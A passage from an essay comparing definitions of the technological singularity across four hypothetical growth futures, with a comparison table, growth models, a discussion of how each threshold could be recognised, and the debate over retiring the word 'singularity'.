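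In the **speed-up** future, AI assistants make all technical and economic progress ten times as fast, but no machine is yet more intelligent than the best people. Ord represents this by replacing the curve A(t) with A(10t). Technology that grew as e^(0.1t) now grows as e^t, so it doubles every eight months instead of every seven years. An economy that grew by 3 per cent a year now grows by 34 per cent.

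**Network.** Lasting organisations of people and AI agents do better research and make better plans than any individual, human or machine. A shared system assigns the work and corrects mistakes. No machine is superhuman by itself, and output grows by 3 per cent a year. Organisations already outperform single minds. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam points out that corporations are already superhuman intelligences of a kind, yet they don't seem to have taken off.

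| Definition | Overtaking | Stall | Speed-up | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and Chalmers: machines design ever more intelligent machines | Yes: they reach 100 times the human level about 25 years after drawing level | No: they still lack some human abilities | Not yet: faster research is not greater intelligence | Only if a whole group counts as one machine |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Yes: machines surpass people at everything | No: people keep some advantages | Not yet: no mind is superhuman | Yes, if the network and its users form one intelligent entity |
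| Vinge: present models of the future fail | Possibly: growth is predictable, but the machines' choices may not be | Briefly: forecasts may fail during the surge and at the stall | The horizon is nearer, at 2.3 years instead of 23, but still recedes | Possibly: outsiders may not understand the network's decisions |
| Turchin and Heylighen: a new level of control | No: intelligence alone adds no new controller | No: the machines only become more efficient | No: the same organisations work faster | Yes, if the shared system really controls its members |
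| Kurzweil (2005): change too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Unclear: machines are ahead, but the pace is unchanged | Only during the surge | Probably: each year brings a decade of change | Perhaps, for people outside the network |
| Kurzweil (2024): people merge with machines | No: human minds stay separate | No: human minds stay separate | No: people only use machines as assistants | Only if the network connects directly to brains |
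| Nordhaus: output grows by over 20% a year | No: it grows by 3% | Perhaps for some years, until the tenfold limit | Yes: it grows by 34% | No: it grows by 3% |
| Kendiukhov's strong singularity: infinite capability by a fixed date | No: an exponential is always finite | No: growth stops at 1,000 | No: a faster exponential is still an exponential | No: nothing goes to infinity |
| Altman: self-reinforcing loops have started | Yes: AI designs better AI | Yes, until the stall | Yes: AI speeds up research | Yes: people and AI improve the system together |
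| Extropians: progress is at its fastest | No: yearly gains keep growing | Yes: just before the stall | No: yearly gains keep growing | No: nothing has begun to slow |
| Eden: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence | Disputed: the percentage growth rate never rises | No: there is no superintelligence | No: there is no superintelligence | Disputed: the network may not count as superintelligent |

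The table leaves out Ulam's remark about human affairs "as we know them", because it gives no condition to apply.

Good's definition and Nordhaus's give opposite results for Overtaking and Speed-up. Someone who heard only that the singularity had happened couldn't tell whether machines had surpassed people or the economy had sped up. Altman's condition holds in all four futures and the strong singularity in none, so neither helps tell the futures apart.

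People who talk about an intelligence explosion also disagree about Overtaking. A 20 per cent gain adds 20 points at a level of 100 and 200 points at a level of 1,000, so growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Thorstad says most authors expect faster than exponential growth. A thousandfold gain takes 38 years in Overtaking, but in a model he cites from Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

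Stall would mislead the people living through it more than any of the other three futures. Until growth stopped, they would have excellent evidence that it was following a hyperbola toward infinity, yet machines would never overtake people. Tadepalli excludes temporary surges like this one by requiring growth to keep accelerating in the long run.

Speed-up is a smaller jump in growth than some in the past. Sandberg describes Hanson's finding that world output fits three periods of exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it about 140 times as fast again. If these shifts count as singularities, at least two have already happened. Another of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days.

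For Network, the difficulty is saying exactly what has changed. Sandberg considers the metasystem transition undefined without a detailed model of the systems that come under control. Heylighen does connect his account to a growth model, in which N is population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT.

Here bT is the population that the world can support. As in Kremer's model, population and technology increase each other, which produces a finite-time singularity. Heylighen explains the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s as a shift towards having fewer children and investing more in each. The growth of technology would then depend more on people's abilities and less on their number. But a network could come under a new level of control without growing in this way, so the equations can't be used to test for the transition.

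### When people could recognise each threshold

In questions for a 2010 philosophy conference, Eden (2010) asked whether and how anyone could refute or confirm the singularity hypothesis. The answer depends on whether its threshold is a level, a rate, an ability, a form of organisation or a limit of knowledge.

People can anticipate a level, and confirm when the world reaches it, if they have a scale and a steady trend. Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times the computing power of all human brains is an example. A level of intelligence would be as easy to recognise only if people agreed on a scale.

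A threshold defined by a growth rate takes longer to confirm, because growth has to continue for some time before anyone can measure it. Statisticians would need about a year of data to confirm growth of 20 per cent a year, and later revisions could reverse a close result. Feedback loops with increasing returns may give some warning. Sandberg suggests looking for them, since even small increasing returns can produce radical growth in models. But the warning is uncertain, because measurements over a limited range can't show whether the returns will last.

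This problem is worse for definitions that set conditions on all future growth. No finite record can confirm that growth will accelerate forever, so people could recognise Tadepalli's threshold only by trusting a model. A forecast that a quantity will become infinite by a fixed date, such as the one from von Foerster's population equation, is easier to refute because it fails if people can still measure a finite value after that date.

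If a machine designs a better machine than its makers could, the laboratory can recognise this threshold as soon as it has tested the new machine. Good's full definition takes much longer to confirm, because people grow confident only as they run out of tasks that the machine can't do. Historical trends give little warning of either threshold. Sandberg thinks such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion, which need not continue any existing trend.

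If the threshold is defined as a form of organisation, the cybernetic test of disturbing the parts could show control during the transition. There may be little to notice beforehand, and it becomes clear only afterwards whether the new level of organisation lasts.

A limit of knowledge is hardest to recognise in time, because forecasters learn that their models have failed only after the predicted dates have passed. Even then, they may not agree on when the change happened. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brad Templeton compares Vinge's singularity to the development of language. People without language couldn't have understood poetry, but nobody can name the moment when language capable of Shakespeare arose. Brian Atkins replied that after a very fast takeoff, people could look back and identify when it happened, and he gave the invented example of a period of 75.8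 hours in 2018. Both can be right, because they are describing transitions of very different lengths. But Atkins is dating an event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and a forecaster's models might fail before or after it.

### The dispute over the word

Templeton wanted a new word because "singularity" misleads people who know the mathematics and means nothing to everyone else. One reader proposed "technological phase change", after the melting of ice. Part of the ice can melt while the rest is still solid, so the change can be real without happening everywhere at once. That comparison would suit Altman's gradual version better than an event horizon does.

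Naam would use "singularity" only if something goes to infinity. He complains that people mean different things by the word, and that it has a nearly religious aura, as an answer to everything from illness to climate change. Dvorsky at first defends a narrow meaning, a blind spot in prediction caused by machines more intelligent than people. He then agrees to retire the word because it describes what people don't know about the future, and suggests more specific terms such as "machine intelligence explosion".

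The best-known organisation to drop the word was the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI. In the forum post *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, the writer worried that the name was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach, and reported that a British friend avoided the word when discussing AI risk because people he knew found the accelerating-change version "a bit mental". But MIRI (2013) said the name changed because Singularity University had bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. The change is therefore weak evidence that the old word had failed. Another post, *The Singularity Wars*, concluded from the episode that it was "time to stop using the word", because its meaning had drifted too far.

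Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* illustrates the drift in meaning with Singularity University, which uses the word for rapid disruption, such as when digital photography became more useful than film. By that definition, singularities are fairly common. Transpolitica still uses the word, but distinguishes its own meaning from four others, because it thinks people must act before the emerging singularity passes beyond human control.

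According to AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions no longer use "singularity" much. Their narrower terms separate the cause of a change, such as an intelligence explosion, from its speed, as in a hard or soft takeoff. For example, ordinary human research might produce a sudden leap, and machines might improve one another gradually.

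The narrower terms can mislead too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts a "slow takeoff" that ends in hyperbolic growth, so it eventually becomes extremely fast. Terms from the debate about AI risk also leave out what matters in some futures that people have called singularities. In Speed-up, the economy accelerates without superintelligence, and in Network, the important change is in how people and machines work together.

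Defenders of "singularity" also argue that people already know the word. One of Templeton's readers pointed out that people who care about the subject can learn the meaning, and that others need only a label they can pronounce. That is a good reason to keep the word as the name of a subject, but it doesn't help anyone test a prediction. *From AGI to ASI* uses the word in a heading and explains in a footnote that people commonly use it for any rapid takeoff, although only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity.
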